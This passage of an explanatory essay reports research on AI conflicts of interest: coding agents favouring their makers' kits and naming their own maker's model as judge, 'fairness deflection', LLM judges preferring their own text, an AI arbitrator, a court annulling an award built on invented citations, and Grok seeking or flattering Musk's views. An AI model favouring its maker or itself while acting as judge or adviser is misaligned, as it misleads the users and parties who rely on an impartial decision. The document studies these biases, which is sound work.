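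Another experiment tested which company's software development kit the agents would use. Such a kit is ready-made code for calling the company's models, so an agent that builds Anthropic's kit into a program brings Anthropic a customer. Each task was a realistic program with one missing function that needed an AI model, for example to summarise text. Nothing in the program pointed to a particular company. The researchers ran 25 tasks five times on each agent with three versions of the prompt, 750 runs in total.

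When given a free choice, Claude Code used Anthropic's kit more than 80 per cent of the time and Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. One version of the prompt listed both kits with identical descriptions. Another described the competitor's kit as faster and better documented, with invented benchmark figures as support. Codex then mostly switched to Anthropic's kit, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic's 88 per cent of the time.

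An agent may have a harmless reason to prefer its maker's tools, since someone who uses Claude Code probably already has an Anthropic account. That reason is much weaker when the agent chooses a judge. The last experiment used 30 scenarios from fields such as election certification, patent examination and contract arbitration, which AI systems have begun to do in practice. In half of the scenarios, the agent appointed one model to a position of authority. In the rest, it assigned an evaluator to each of four answers, which came from Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok. The experiment used four versions of the prompt and had 1,200 runs in total.

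When Codex and Claude Code could name any model as judge, both almost always chose one from their own maker. Codex did so less often when the prompt listed four candidates, and it generally followed a recommendation to choose a different model, while Claude Code kept choosing Claude.

The article compares these results with 25 per cent, the rate expected from a random choice among four models. But if one model really were the best arbitrator, an impartial expert would choose it every time. The disagreement between the agents is better evidence of bias. Given the same scenarios, each agent chose its own maker's model, so they can't both have been picking the best candidate.

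The researchers also looked for a pattern they call fairness deflection, in which an agent declines to let its own model grade that model's answer but still gives it other evaluator positions. If the four answers are competing, a model that grades only its rivals still has a conflict of interest, even though it appears to have stepped aside as a judge.

### The same model without its wrapper

The researchers then gave the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.6 directly through Anthropic's API, without the Claude Code wrapper.

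| Decision by Claude Opus 4.6 | In Claude Code | Without the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Used Anthropic's kit | Over 80% | 22% |
| Used Anthropic's kit although the prompt called OpenAI's better | 88% | 16% |
| Appointed Claude as judge although the prompt recommended a competitor | 92% | 7% |

The model was the same in both columns, so a fixed preference inside it would have appeared in both. The 85-point difference in the last row must therefore come from something the wrapper adds. *The Quiet Bundling* concludes that a recommendation from Claude Code comes from the wrapper rather than the model.

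This conclusion goes slightly too far, because a wrapper influences a model mainly by giving it text to interpret. Claude Code includes a list of "skills", sets of instructions that the model can load for particular jobs. One of them, claude-api, is for work with Anthropic's kit. Its description explains when to load the skill and does not tell the model to prefer Anthropic. But in one run, the model inferred such a preference, citing the description and the fact that it was Claude as grounds for choosing Anthropic. In the same written reasoning, it noted that the benchmark figures seemed designed to push it towards OpenAI. The researchers had indeed made the figures up for that purpose, so some of Claude Code's resistance may have been reasonable.

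The researchers could not establish why Claude Code chooses Claude as judge. They have no reasoning from that experiment that mentions the skill. They guess that the wrapper gives the model a general sense that it is Claude and should prefer Claude. They compared the whole wrapper with no wrapper, and removing the system prompt, the tools and the skills one at a time would show which of them matters. Even for the software kits, a model's written reasoning may leave out part of what caused its choice.

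The 7 per cent figure also does not show that the model is impartial without its wrapper, because the prompt had recommended a competitor and the model may have followed that advice. The article gives no results for GPT-5.3 outside Codex, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's wrapper has a similar effect.

### Preferences that remain in a neutral wrapper

Other models favour their makers even in a wrapper that none of those makers owns. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested agents mainly in OpenCode, an open-source wrapper that works with many companies' models. They used 20 kinds of programming task for which several cloud companies offer comparable services, such as storing files or converting speech to text.

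A model might choose Google's service because it is popular, so the researchers compared each model with three from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which have no known ties to the cloud companies in the test. If Google's model picked Google 60 times in 100 and the unaffiliated models picked it 40 times, the bias would be 20 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 18.8 points when it answered a single prompt and 39.2 points when it worked as an agent on a ten-file program. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the figures were 7.9 and 18.2 points, counting Microsoft's services as OpenAI's because the companies are partners.

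An early choice of provider also tended to carry over into later files. About three-quarters of Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs used a Google service in the first file. In those programs, about 90 per cent of the services chosen in later files were also Google's, even though those files did unrelated work.

Catal and colleagues did not test Anthropic's models, so their results don't conflict with the Claude Code comparison. But the results show that an operator can't always remove the bias by replacing the maker's wrapper. The researchers make no claim about what causes the bias. Training on a large amount of Google's own documentation, for example, could make a model favour Google without anyone intending it.

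A similar preference appears when people ask which model to use. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI companies for uses such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with the models' scores on performance benchmarks. On average, models ranked their own maker 0.2 positions higher than the scores justified, which is equivalent to moving it up one place in one of every five rankings. OpenAI's models showed the strongest bias.

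Benchmarks cover only some of what makes a model useful, so a ranking can depart from them for good reasons. It is harder to explain why the departures favoured the maker at all three companies. Still, 0.2 positions is a small bias, and someone who reads a ranking can see the alternatives, whereas a coding agent writes one company's name into the program.

### Models that grade their own text

A model can also favour text that it wrote, even if nobody mentions its maker. Much of the research on this builds on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), in which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed pairs of news summaries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In each pair, the model had written one summary, and a different model or a person had written the other. The researchers asked each model which summary was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 recognised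 its own 73.5 per cent of the time, and the models tended to prefer their own summaries.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further to change how well they recognised their own text. The better a model was at this, the more strongly it favoured its own summaries. In another test, the researchers swapped the names on the summaries. The GPT models then preferred whichever summary had their own name on it for one of the two collections of articles, but there was no clear effect for the other. The researchers took this as evidence, though not proof, that recognition causes the preference.

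These models were also unreliable judges in general. When Panickssery and colleagues showed them the same two summaries in the opposite order, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 58 per cent and Llama 2 89 per cent. The researchers therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. A shop that used a model to settle refund claims would need the same precaution, or the outcome might depend on whose account the model read first.

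### Separating favouritism from quality

A model's preference for its own answers is justified when they are better than its rivals' answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks, whose answers researchers can check. They looked at pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct.

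When Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest models tested, judged answers to maths problems and preferred its own, its answer was correct about 97 per cent of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86 per cent of the time. Both figures are possible because such cases were rare. A test that included only one of these figures would make the model look like either an excellent judge or a badly biased one.

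Even the 86 per cent may not be favouritism, because a judge that can't solve a problem often can't recognise the solution either. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge then compared the replacement with the same better answer. If it favours the replacement just as strongly, it can't be doing so because it wrote the answer.

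On factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average 35.5 per cent probability of being the better answer. It gave other models' wrong answers almost the same probability, so it judged poorly but did not favour itself. The larger Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4 per cent and other models' about 42 per cent, an apparent self-preference of roughly 23 percentage points. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained after correcting for how judges rated other models' wrong answers. In a rerun of the news summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed no extra preference for their own inferior summaries.

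Newer models still show some bias under strict conditions. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judge models whether code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. However, 97 per cent of its verdicts were correct, so the ratio compares two uncommon errors. Part of the gap may arise because GPT-5's own code probably failed on harder problems, though the researchers report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty.

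Many questions have no answer that a computer can check, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) and *Play Favorites* (2025) compare a model's scores for its own text with scores from independent judges. *Play Favorites* also accounts for some judges being stricter than others. Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models as the standard for medical conversations and found that self-preference changed some models' scores by up to 10 points. Using a panel of judges instead of one reduced the bias in their tests but did not remove it.

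Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test by having ten recent models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored their own and one another's sets from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets 4.88 on average and other models' sets 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. The researchers found no overall self-preference after they adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

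When sets of equal quality were then labelled, models scored those labelled "your own selection" 0.43 points higher than those labelled "another language model", whichever model had really chosen the set. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for sets labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for sets labelled as another model's. The coding agents in *The Quiet Bundling* showed no such effect when they graded labelled code. This may be because the quality of code is more objective than that of a set of story elements, which leaves less room for a label to influence the grade.

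Ansari and colleagues did find self-preference without labels, but their models ranked medical answers that they had written in full. A model might favour the style or reasoning in such answers, which a choice from a fixed list lacks.

### A preference for AI-written text in general

Some models prefer text by other AI models as well as their own. Laurito and colleagues found that models had this preference when judging product advertisements, but people did not. The final version of their study, published in PNAS in July 2025, also covers scientific abstracts and film summaries, where the gap between models and people was smaller. Models chose GPT-4's abstracts 78 per cent of the time, and human research assistants chose them 61 per cent of the time. For film summaries, the figures were 70 and 58 per cent.

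The study uses human choices to control for quality. If GPT-4 simply described products better, people should have preferred its descriptions too. The control used only six human assistants for each kind of text, and it assumes that people's preferences are the right standard. Critics suggested that the models might be responding to effective communication. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues answer in *Reply to Yu et al* (2025) that if AI text is effective only with AI readers, people who write their own text are still at a disadvantage. They agree that the human comparison needs more participants.

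*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* warns that self-preference could favour job applicants who write with the same AI system the employer uses to screen them, putting other applicants at a disadvantage.

### When one model writes, ranks and judges

AI systems already review a lot of their own work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 208,145 proposed software changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that the same AI product had both written and reviewed, and 45,269 that one product had written and another had reviewed. Three of the four products that could be compared left, on average, 58 to 65 per cent more comments per change on their own code. This gives no sign of leniency, but a few changes with very many comments account for most of the difference, and the number of comments doesn't show whether a reviewer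 missed serious faults.

None of these studies tested refund claims, so applying them to the vacuum cleaner shop takes some judgement. Besides favouring its own product page, the assistant might favour some customers over others. If it responds to AI prose as the models in the PNAS study did, a customer who had a chatbot write her complaint might do better than a customer with the same evidence who wrote her own. The shop could reduce both risks by giving the assistant only the facts of each side's case in a standard form. It could also easily avoid the effect of labels by removing any note that the assistant wrote the page.

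Mistakes that the writer and judge share are harder to remove. Suppose the manufacturer's data sheet gives a running time of one hour "in eco mode", and the assistant overlooked those words when it wrote the page. It may overlook them again when it checks the page against the data sheet. This would not count as favouritism in Roytburg's test, because the assistant might accept the same mistake from another model. But the customer would still lose her refund. Using a different model as judge would help her only if it read the data sheet more carefully.

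Biases in different roles can also reinforce each other. Suppose 1,000 shoppers ask the assistant to choose between two equally good cleaners, and a tenth of the buyers of each have a valid complaint. The assistant wrote the page for one cleaner, and the manufacturer wrote the other. An impartial assistant would send 500 shoppers to each. If the assistant favours its own page and sends 700 to that cleaner, 70 will have valid complaints. If it then wrongly refuses refunds to a fifth of them, 14 customers lose money they were owed, compared with 10 if only the refund decisions were biased.

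The refusals also distort the shop's records. The favoured cleaner now has 56 refunds among 700 buyers, or 8 per cent, while the other has 30 among 300, or 10 per cent. If the shop uses refund rates to rank its products, the assistant's refusals will make its favoured cleaner look more reliable, and the assistant will recommend that cleaner to even more people.

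## AI arbitrators and disputes over what a chatbot said

The vacuum cleaner shop's customer wants a refund because of something the shop's own software promised. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger took a similar complaint to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a public body that decides small claims in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a refund.

### The bereavement fare

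Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers on 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died in Ontario. It answered that he could apply for the lower fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page on the site, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, booked flights to Toronto and back at the full fare, and applied for the reduction within a week.

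Air Canada refused to give Moffatt a refund, even after one of its representatives admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada told the tribunal that it could not be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The correct information elsewhere on the site did not help Air Canada, because customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another. Rivers found that the airline had not taken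 reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

The passenger got his money because someone outside the company decided the dispute. Air Canada already had a screenshot of the chat and had admitted the mistake, so another internal review would have had the evidence, but not a reviewer with a reason to rule against the airline. Rivers also made Air Canada prove its defence. The airline said that its contract terms excluded the refund but did not supply them, so he rejected the argument, whereas an employee might have accepted it without checking the terms.

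### How the AI arbitrator works

Many business contracts send disputes to arbitration, in which the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle the matter, usually without an appeal. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit, is the largest private provider of arbitration. In November 2025 it launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses (AAA, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025).

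The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) require both parties to agree to the process. The party making the claim files it online and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and a human arbitrator's pay. The other party has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the fee. If the parties had already agreed to bring the dispute to the AAA, it then goes through ordinary arbitration.

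Each side then submits its arguments and evidence, with ten business days for each round. The software summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and both parties can comment on the summaries. Neither the software nor the human arbitrator may consider anything outside the submissions. This rule helps protect against the kind of untested evidence that troubled the Supreme Court in *Murchison*.

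The software also picks the human arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) roster. According to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator*, the software then drafts a summary of the key issues for the arbitrator to edit. Next, it drafts an analysis of each issue, on which the arbitrator can give feedback. Finally, it drafts an award with reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part before signing the award, which is due five business days after the parties' deadline for commenting on the summaries.

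The parties never see the issue analyses or the draft award. If the software describes a contract clause correctly in its summary but misapplies it in its analysis, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award is issued. After that, the arbitrator can correct clerical and calculation errors but cannot reconsider the decision.

The AAA advertises the process as "100% Human Judgment", but its rules have the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI arbitrator. The human arbitrator has full authority to reject that decision, but someone with a few days and a plausible draft may accept conclusions they would not have reached on their own.

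The AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm. *All rise for JudgeGPT* (Feiner, 2026) reports that it runs on OpenAI's models. The AAA trained it on past construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled. LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025) puts the number of awards at more than 1,500. Past awards are a sensible source of expertise, but the system could also have learned any bias in them, such as a tendency to favour main contractors over subcontractors.

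### Speed, cost and access

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says its AI arbitrator resolves cases 20 to 25 per cent faster and saves at least 35 per cent of the cost. Its product page attributes these figures to "early results", but the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to "early testing". Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AI arbitrator had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it. The product page still does not give the number of completed cases.

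The AAA's figures for time savings also differ. Feiner reports that comparable cases usually take a human arbitrator 60 to 75 days and that the AAA projected 30 to 45 days with the AI arbitrator. That would be a saving of 40 to 50 per cent, about twice the figure on the product page.

Even the smaller saving would be worth having. Bridget McCormack, then president of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), told Feiner that most small and medium businesses in the US can't afford legal help and that a single dispute can ruin them. Such businesses, together with people without lawyers, account for nearly 40 per cent of the AAA's commercial and construction cases, according to its *Faster. Better. Smarter*. Someone who can't afford a careful human judge may have to choose between an AI-assisted decision and no decision.

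People may also accept such a decision more readily than one would expect. Feiner describes an experiment published in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology in 2022, in which participants rated hypothetical proceedings before human judges as fairer than those before AI judges. But they thought it fairer to be heard by an AI judge than not to be heard at all. McCormack says parties like being asked whether the AI arbitrator has understood their case. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who use AI regularly trust it more than those who do not. However, people who already trust AI are probably more likely to use it.

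Human adjudicators also make mistakes, as Rivers did in Moffatt's case. He added $380, $62.12 and $22.11 and got $474.23, which is $10 too much, and he put the total price of the two tickets $10 too low. With correct sums, Moffatt would have received another $20 in damages. Software that checked the arithmetic would have caught both errors without deciding any part of the dispute.

The AAA's process is still far too expensive for a case like Moffatt's, since its fee is several times what he won. The tribunal charged him $125, which Air Canada had to repay. But he had to wait until February 2024 for a decision about flights he took in November 2022. A consumer with a small claim would benefit most from an independent body that used AI to decide cases in days for a few dollars, and that companies could not refuse to use.

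### An arbitrator who cited invented law

In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, decided on 22 April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court set aside the award of an arbitrator who had relied on AI without checking its work. The award's reasoning rested on legal authorities that did not exist. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

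The dispute was about roughly C$1.2 million for services a clinic provided to a public healthcare institution between 2019 and 2022, according to Gleiss Lutz. Their agreement gave a party 90 days to submit a dispute. Blakes' *When AI Hallucinates the Law* reports that ARIHQ, the association bringing the claim, sent its notice three years after the dispute arose. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, ruled that the deadline was valid and dismissed the claim in August 2025.

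ARIHQ then asked the court to annul the award. Law firms give different counts of the false citations, but Gluckstein's *An Algorithm Is Not an Arbitrator* explains that three of them were the only authorities cited in the arbitrator's own reasoning. The award's other citations appeared in its summaries of the parties' arguments.

Justice Martin Sheehan annulled the award on grounds of procedural fairness, in particular the principle that a decision-maker must hear both sides. Decision-makers cannot delegate their authority, and the invented citations showed that Jeanniot had relied on AI to draft the award. The arbitration had therefore not followed the required procedure, and that failure is one of the few grounds for annulment in Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains that Quebec courts cannot annul an award for a legal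 error, even one that concerns public policy, and that Sheehan in any case found the 90-day deadline valid.

Sheehan gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026). The new arbitrator could well dismiss the claim again, but the annulment would still matter because ARIHQ had agreed to accept a particular person's judgement and had not received it.

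The court noted that an award may stand if AI had only a minimal or secondary role, according to Taylor Wessing's *Quebec Cour superieure hebt Schiedsspruch wegen halluzinierender KI auf* (2026). It is unclear whether the AAA's process would meet that condition. Its software frames the issues, analyses them and writes the first draft, which is hardly a secondary role. But both parties agree to this in advance, and a trained arbitrator must review every step. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) still identifies a risk that a losing party will argue that the arbitrator exceeded their powers. A US petitioner made that argument in *LaPaglia v. Valve*, alleging that an arbitrator had used AI to draft the decision. Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards* reports that the court dismissed the petition on jurisdictional grounds, so the argument remains untested.

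Invented citations are easy to prove, but Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI when there are none. Under the AAA's rules, this would be difficult for a losing party, which has not seen the AI's draft and so can't compare it with the final award. The party has also agreed not to call the arbitrator or the AAA's staff to testify, and the AAA can withhold case documents that it considers privileged or confidential.

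The AAA could provide better evidence by publishing how often its arbitrators change the outcome in a draft. A low rate would be ambiguous, because the drafts might be good. A stronger test would be to give arbitrators mock cases with serious errors planted in the drafts and count how many of the errors they find.

### Existing rules on independence

Courts rarely review whether an arbitrator decided correctly, so the law relies heavily on the arbitrator's independence. Many countries base their arbitration statutes on the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template that requires arbitrators to disclose anything likely to raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality or independence. A court can set aside an award if, for example, a party could not present its case or the tribunal did not follow the agreed procedure. McCarthy Tétrault's *High Deference, Narrow Grounds* (2026) calls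 the grounds for doing so narrow. In the US, the Federal Arbitration Act lets courts set aside an award if an arbitrator showed "evident partiality" or exceeded their powers, among other grounds.

One biased arbitrator can be enough to undo an award. *Vento Motorcycles, Inc. v. United Mexican States* (Plotkin, 2026) describes a case in which Ontario's Court of Appeal set aside an award because of justifiable doubts about the impartiality of one of the three arbitrators. In *Williams*, the US Supreme Court took a similar view of judges on a panel.

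The AAA's rules require the human arbitrator to disclose any bias, financial interest in the outcome or relationship with a party. If a party objects on these grounds, the AAA replaces the arbitrator. No rule requires disclosure about the software, such as which model it runs on or whether the model's developer does business with a party. A party that distrusts the model can refuse the process at the start, but must decide without this information.

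For online platforms, Articles 20 and 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act set out two levels of review. Under Article 20, a user can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months after it removes a post, restricts a listing or suspends an account. Small companies are generally exempt. Qualified staff must supervise the platform's decision on the complaint, which may not rely solely on automated means, but those staff can all be employees of the platform.

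Article 21 adds review by a certified outside body. The user can choose any body certified for that kind of dispute, and its members' pay must not depend on the outcome. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. A user who loses does not normally have to cover the platform's costs. But the body's decision isn't binding, so the user can't enforce it in court, whereas Moffatt could have enforced the decision in his case. Article 21 also has no equivalent of Article 20's limit on automation, so a certified body could probably use an AI system much like the AAA's.

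Neither article covers refund claims. A seller could use them to challenge Amazon's removal of a listing, but not an A-to-z ruling. Moffatt could not have used them, even in Europe, because an airline that refuses a refund is not moderating content.

### A company whose own AI decides complaints

Suppose Air Canada had used an unbiased AI agent to decide refund requests. The agent would have checked Moffatt's request against the bereavement policy and refused it because he had already travelled. That decision would have applied the policy accurately but still been wrong, because the airline had misinformed Moffatt about the policy and owed him damages. An agent that only applies company policy never considers whether the company misinformed the customer.

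An operator could correct this by instructing the agent to treat the chatbot's statements as the company's own. The agent would also need the record of the chat. Moffatt had taken a screenshot, but many customers wouldn't think to, leaving only the company with the evidence, so the operator should keep every chat and send the customer a copy.

Even with these measures, the operator still has a financial reason to refuse claims. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 customers the same wrong advice and each loses $650. If the company refuses every claim, and 20 customers go to a tribunal and win $812 each, it pays about $16,000 instead of $650,000. An outside tribunal helps the few who reach it but puts little pressure on the company to treat the others fairly. An agent that learned from the cost of its past decisions could learn to refuse valid claims even if nobody had told it to.

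The company's AI is less of a problem if it can only approve claims. A shop might let its agent grant any refund under $100 and pass the rest to a person. A biased agent could delay a customer's refund but not deny it. But if that person works for the shop, the customer still needs a cheap way to appeal a refusal to someone outside it.

### An arbitrator on the same model as a party's adviser

Suppose an independent decision-maker uses software that is not independent. A roofing contractor asks ChatGPT whether it has a claim against a building owner, then has ChatGPT write its submissions. The owner's lawyer writes hers without AI. The AI arbitrator, which also runs on OpenAI's models, analyses both and drafts an award.

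The contractor's submissions may benefit from models' preference for AI-written text, though nobody has shown that this preference affects arbitration awards. Having the software summarise both sides in the same style might reduce any such benefit, provided the summaries don't favour the contractor's arguments.

A shared misreading of the contract would do more harm than favouritism towards ChatGPT's writing. If ChatGPT and the AI arbitrator both overlook an exception in the payment clause, the owner's lawyer can still point it out in her submissions. But if both sides had relied on ChatGPT, the favouritism would roughly cancel out, while perhaps nobody would mention the exception and the human arbitrator would have to find it in the contract.

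The AAA has itself created a version of this situation. Its Resolution Simulator gives one party a non-binding decision on a dispute, with no human arbitrator, based on material that party uploads for both sides. The AAA announced at launch that the simulator used "the same reasoning and analysis" as the AI arbitrator (American Arbitration Association, 2026). It offers the tool for testing strategies "before, during, or outside a binding arbitration process" (American Arbitration Association, *Resolution Simulator*).

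A simulation can help a party recognise a weak case and settle it, which saves both sides money. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator* stresses that the simulator and the arbitrator are separate tools with different purposes. But the simulator lets one party test its arguments on a system very similar to the one that will decide its case. A contractor could try several versions of an argument and submit the one that did best. A human arbitrator who gave one party a private preview would have to disclose it, and the other party would almost certainly object.

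The AAA could require parties to disclose any simulation of the same dispute, or it could give both sides the same access to simulations. It could also bar simulations once a case begins, though the contractor could still practise beforehand.

For AI arbitrators in general, Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* proposes recording which model and version a case uses, letting parties challenge a model, and replacing a single model with a panel of several. Disclosing the model would be easy and would let a party find out if the arbitrator uses the same model as its opponent's adviser. A panel would help with mistakes that only one model makes, but less with mistakes that many models share. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a panel reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

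A shared model does not by itself create a conflict of interest in Rodwin's sense, because the AAA does not gain if the contractor wins. That would change if OpenAI were a party to the dispute, because the AAA would then be using a party's own product to draft the decision. It would need either a model from another company or an arbitrator who worked without a model.

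## Grok on X as writer, recommender and fact-checker

Users of the social network X can ask an AI system, Grok, whether a post is true. Elon Musk controls the company that runs X and develops Grok, so a user may ask Grok to check a claim by or about its owner. Grok models also help choose which posts people see, and they write many of the corrections below those posts.

### What carries the name Grok

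SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) reports that X has used Grok since 2024 to generate text and images and to give users context on posts. Other software on X shares Grok's name or underlying code. X (2026) describes the feed software in the notes to its published code, dated May. Miller, Baxter and colleagues run Community Notes, the short corrections that appear below misleading posts, for X. Their paper, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), describes how AI writes the notes and covers June.

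| Task on X | Software | Relation to the Grok chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Answering users, producing text and images | Grok | The chatbot itself |
| Ranking the "For You" feed | Phoenix | A separate model built with code from Grok-1 |
| Drafting Community Notes | Grok 4.20 and CN Grok | A general Grok model and a version trained for notes |
| Screening those drafts | Several filters | At least one is a customised Grok model |
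| Deciding which notes appear | Human ratings and a formula | None |

Phoenix, which writes no text, uses a user's history of likes, replies and other actions to predict how likely she is to like, reply to or share a new post, or to block its author. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 3 and a block −10. A useful post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.13. An infuriating post with a 2 per cent chance of a like, a 10 per cent chance of a reply and a 0.5 per cent chance of a block scores 0.27, so it ranks higher. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study which found that the real feed wrongly counts outrage as interest.

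A separate module places ads in the feed and accounts for nearby sensitive content. The ranker is still indirectly linked to revenue, because a feed that holds people's attention has room for more ads. The release covers only the feed, so it doesn't show whether advertising affects Grok's answers.

In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, researcher Gregor Wiedemann says that earlier versions of the code directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts. He considers the new code less transparent than it looks. Phoenix learns its preferences in training, so a bias towards Musk could now exist without appearing in the code. X has released a small trained version that outsiders can run, but it may not behave like the one in use.

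### Asking Grok whether a post is true

A user who doubts a post can tag Grok in a reply, and Grok answers in public below it. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025. Users asked Grok to verify something in about 18 per cent of the requests and asked for other information in another 37 per cent. Most answers reached only a small audience.

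The best argument for building a fact-checker into the network is speed. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) sampled a tenth of the replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true". Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. Only 3.3 per cent of the 29,294 posts in their main sample ever displayed a Community Note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

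Grok can also confirm that a post is true, and did so for 51.4 per cent of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict. X's rules do not allow Community Notes to do this, although contributors had written 2,981 confirming notes on the posts in the sample. Someone who wrongly doubts an accurate post can therefore get confirmation from Grok but not from Community Notes.

Many of Grok's answers are hard to check. Only 30 per cent named a source or included a link. Another 60 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

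Wack and Warren also summarise a study of accuracy by Thomas Renault and colleagues, who had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts. Grok-3, a model from 2025, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3 per cent). Many of these posts must have been hard to classify, so the 42 per cent of cases in which Grok-3 disagreed with a fact-checker can't all be counted as errors.

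To check the newer answers, Wack and Warren gave 600 of the questions to a model from Perplexity. Where it could reach a conclusion, its answer matched 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones. This makes it unlikely that Grok was answering at random or agreeing with everyone. But two models can make the same mistake, so a check by people would be stronger evidence.

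### Questions about Musk

These averages are weak evidence about Grok's conflict of interest, because few of the posts may have been about Musk. Erickson suggests that Grok could remind users who ask about Musk that it is unlikely to be neutral.

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects. xAI, Grok's developer, explained that when someone asked for the model's opinion, it reasoned that an AI has none and looked for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. xAI then changed the system prompt. If that explanation is right, Grok followed its owner without being told to. In one run, Claude Code reasoned similarly when it chose Anthropic's software kit.

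Fortune (2025) reported that Grok also praised Adolf Hitler in posts that month. xAI blamed an update to the software around the model and then removed that update. The episode had nothing to do with loyalty to Musk, but it shows how much the software around a model can change a public fact-checker's behaviour.

In November 2025, Grok flattered Musk, for example by rating him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said users had manipulated it with adversarial prompts, which are questions designed to provoke a bad answer. A researcher could test this explanation by asking the same questions about another executive. If Grok praised that executive just as much, the wording of the questions would explain the praise.

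xAI publishes the prompts for the chatbot and for the account that replies on X, which would expose a crude instruction to protect Musk. But in August 2026 the public copy was nine months old, and a published prompt can't reveal a preference that the model acquired in training.

### How a Community Note gets published

Volunteers decide which Community Notes appear on X. A contributor writes a note on a post, and others rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

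Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at the core of the scoring. It predicts the rating *r* that user *u* gives note *n*:

*r*ᵤₙ = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

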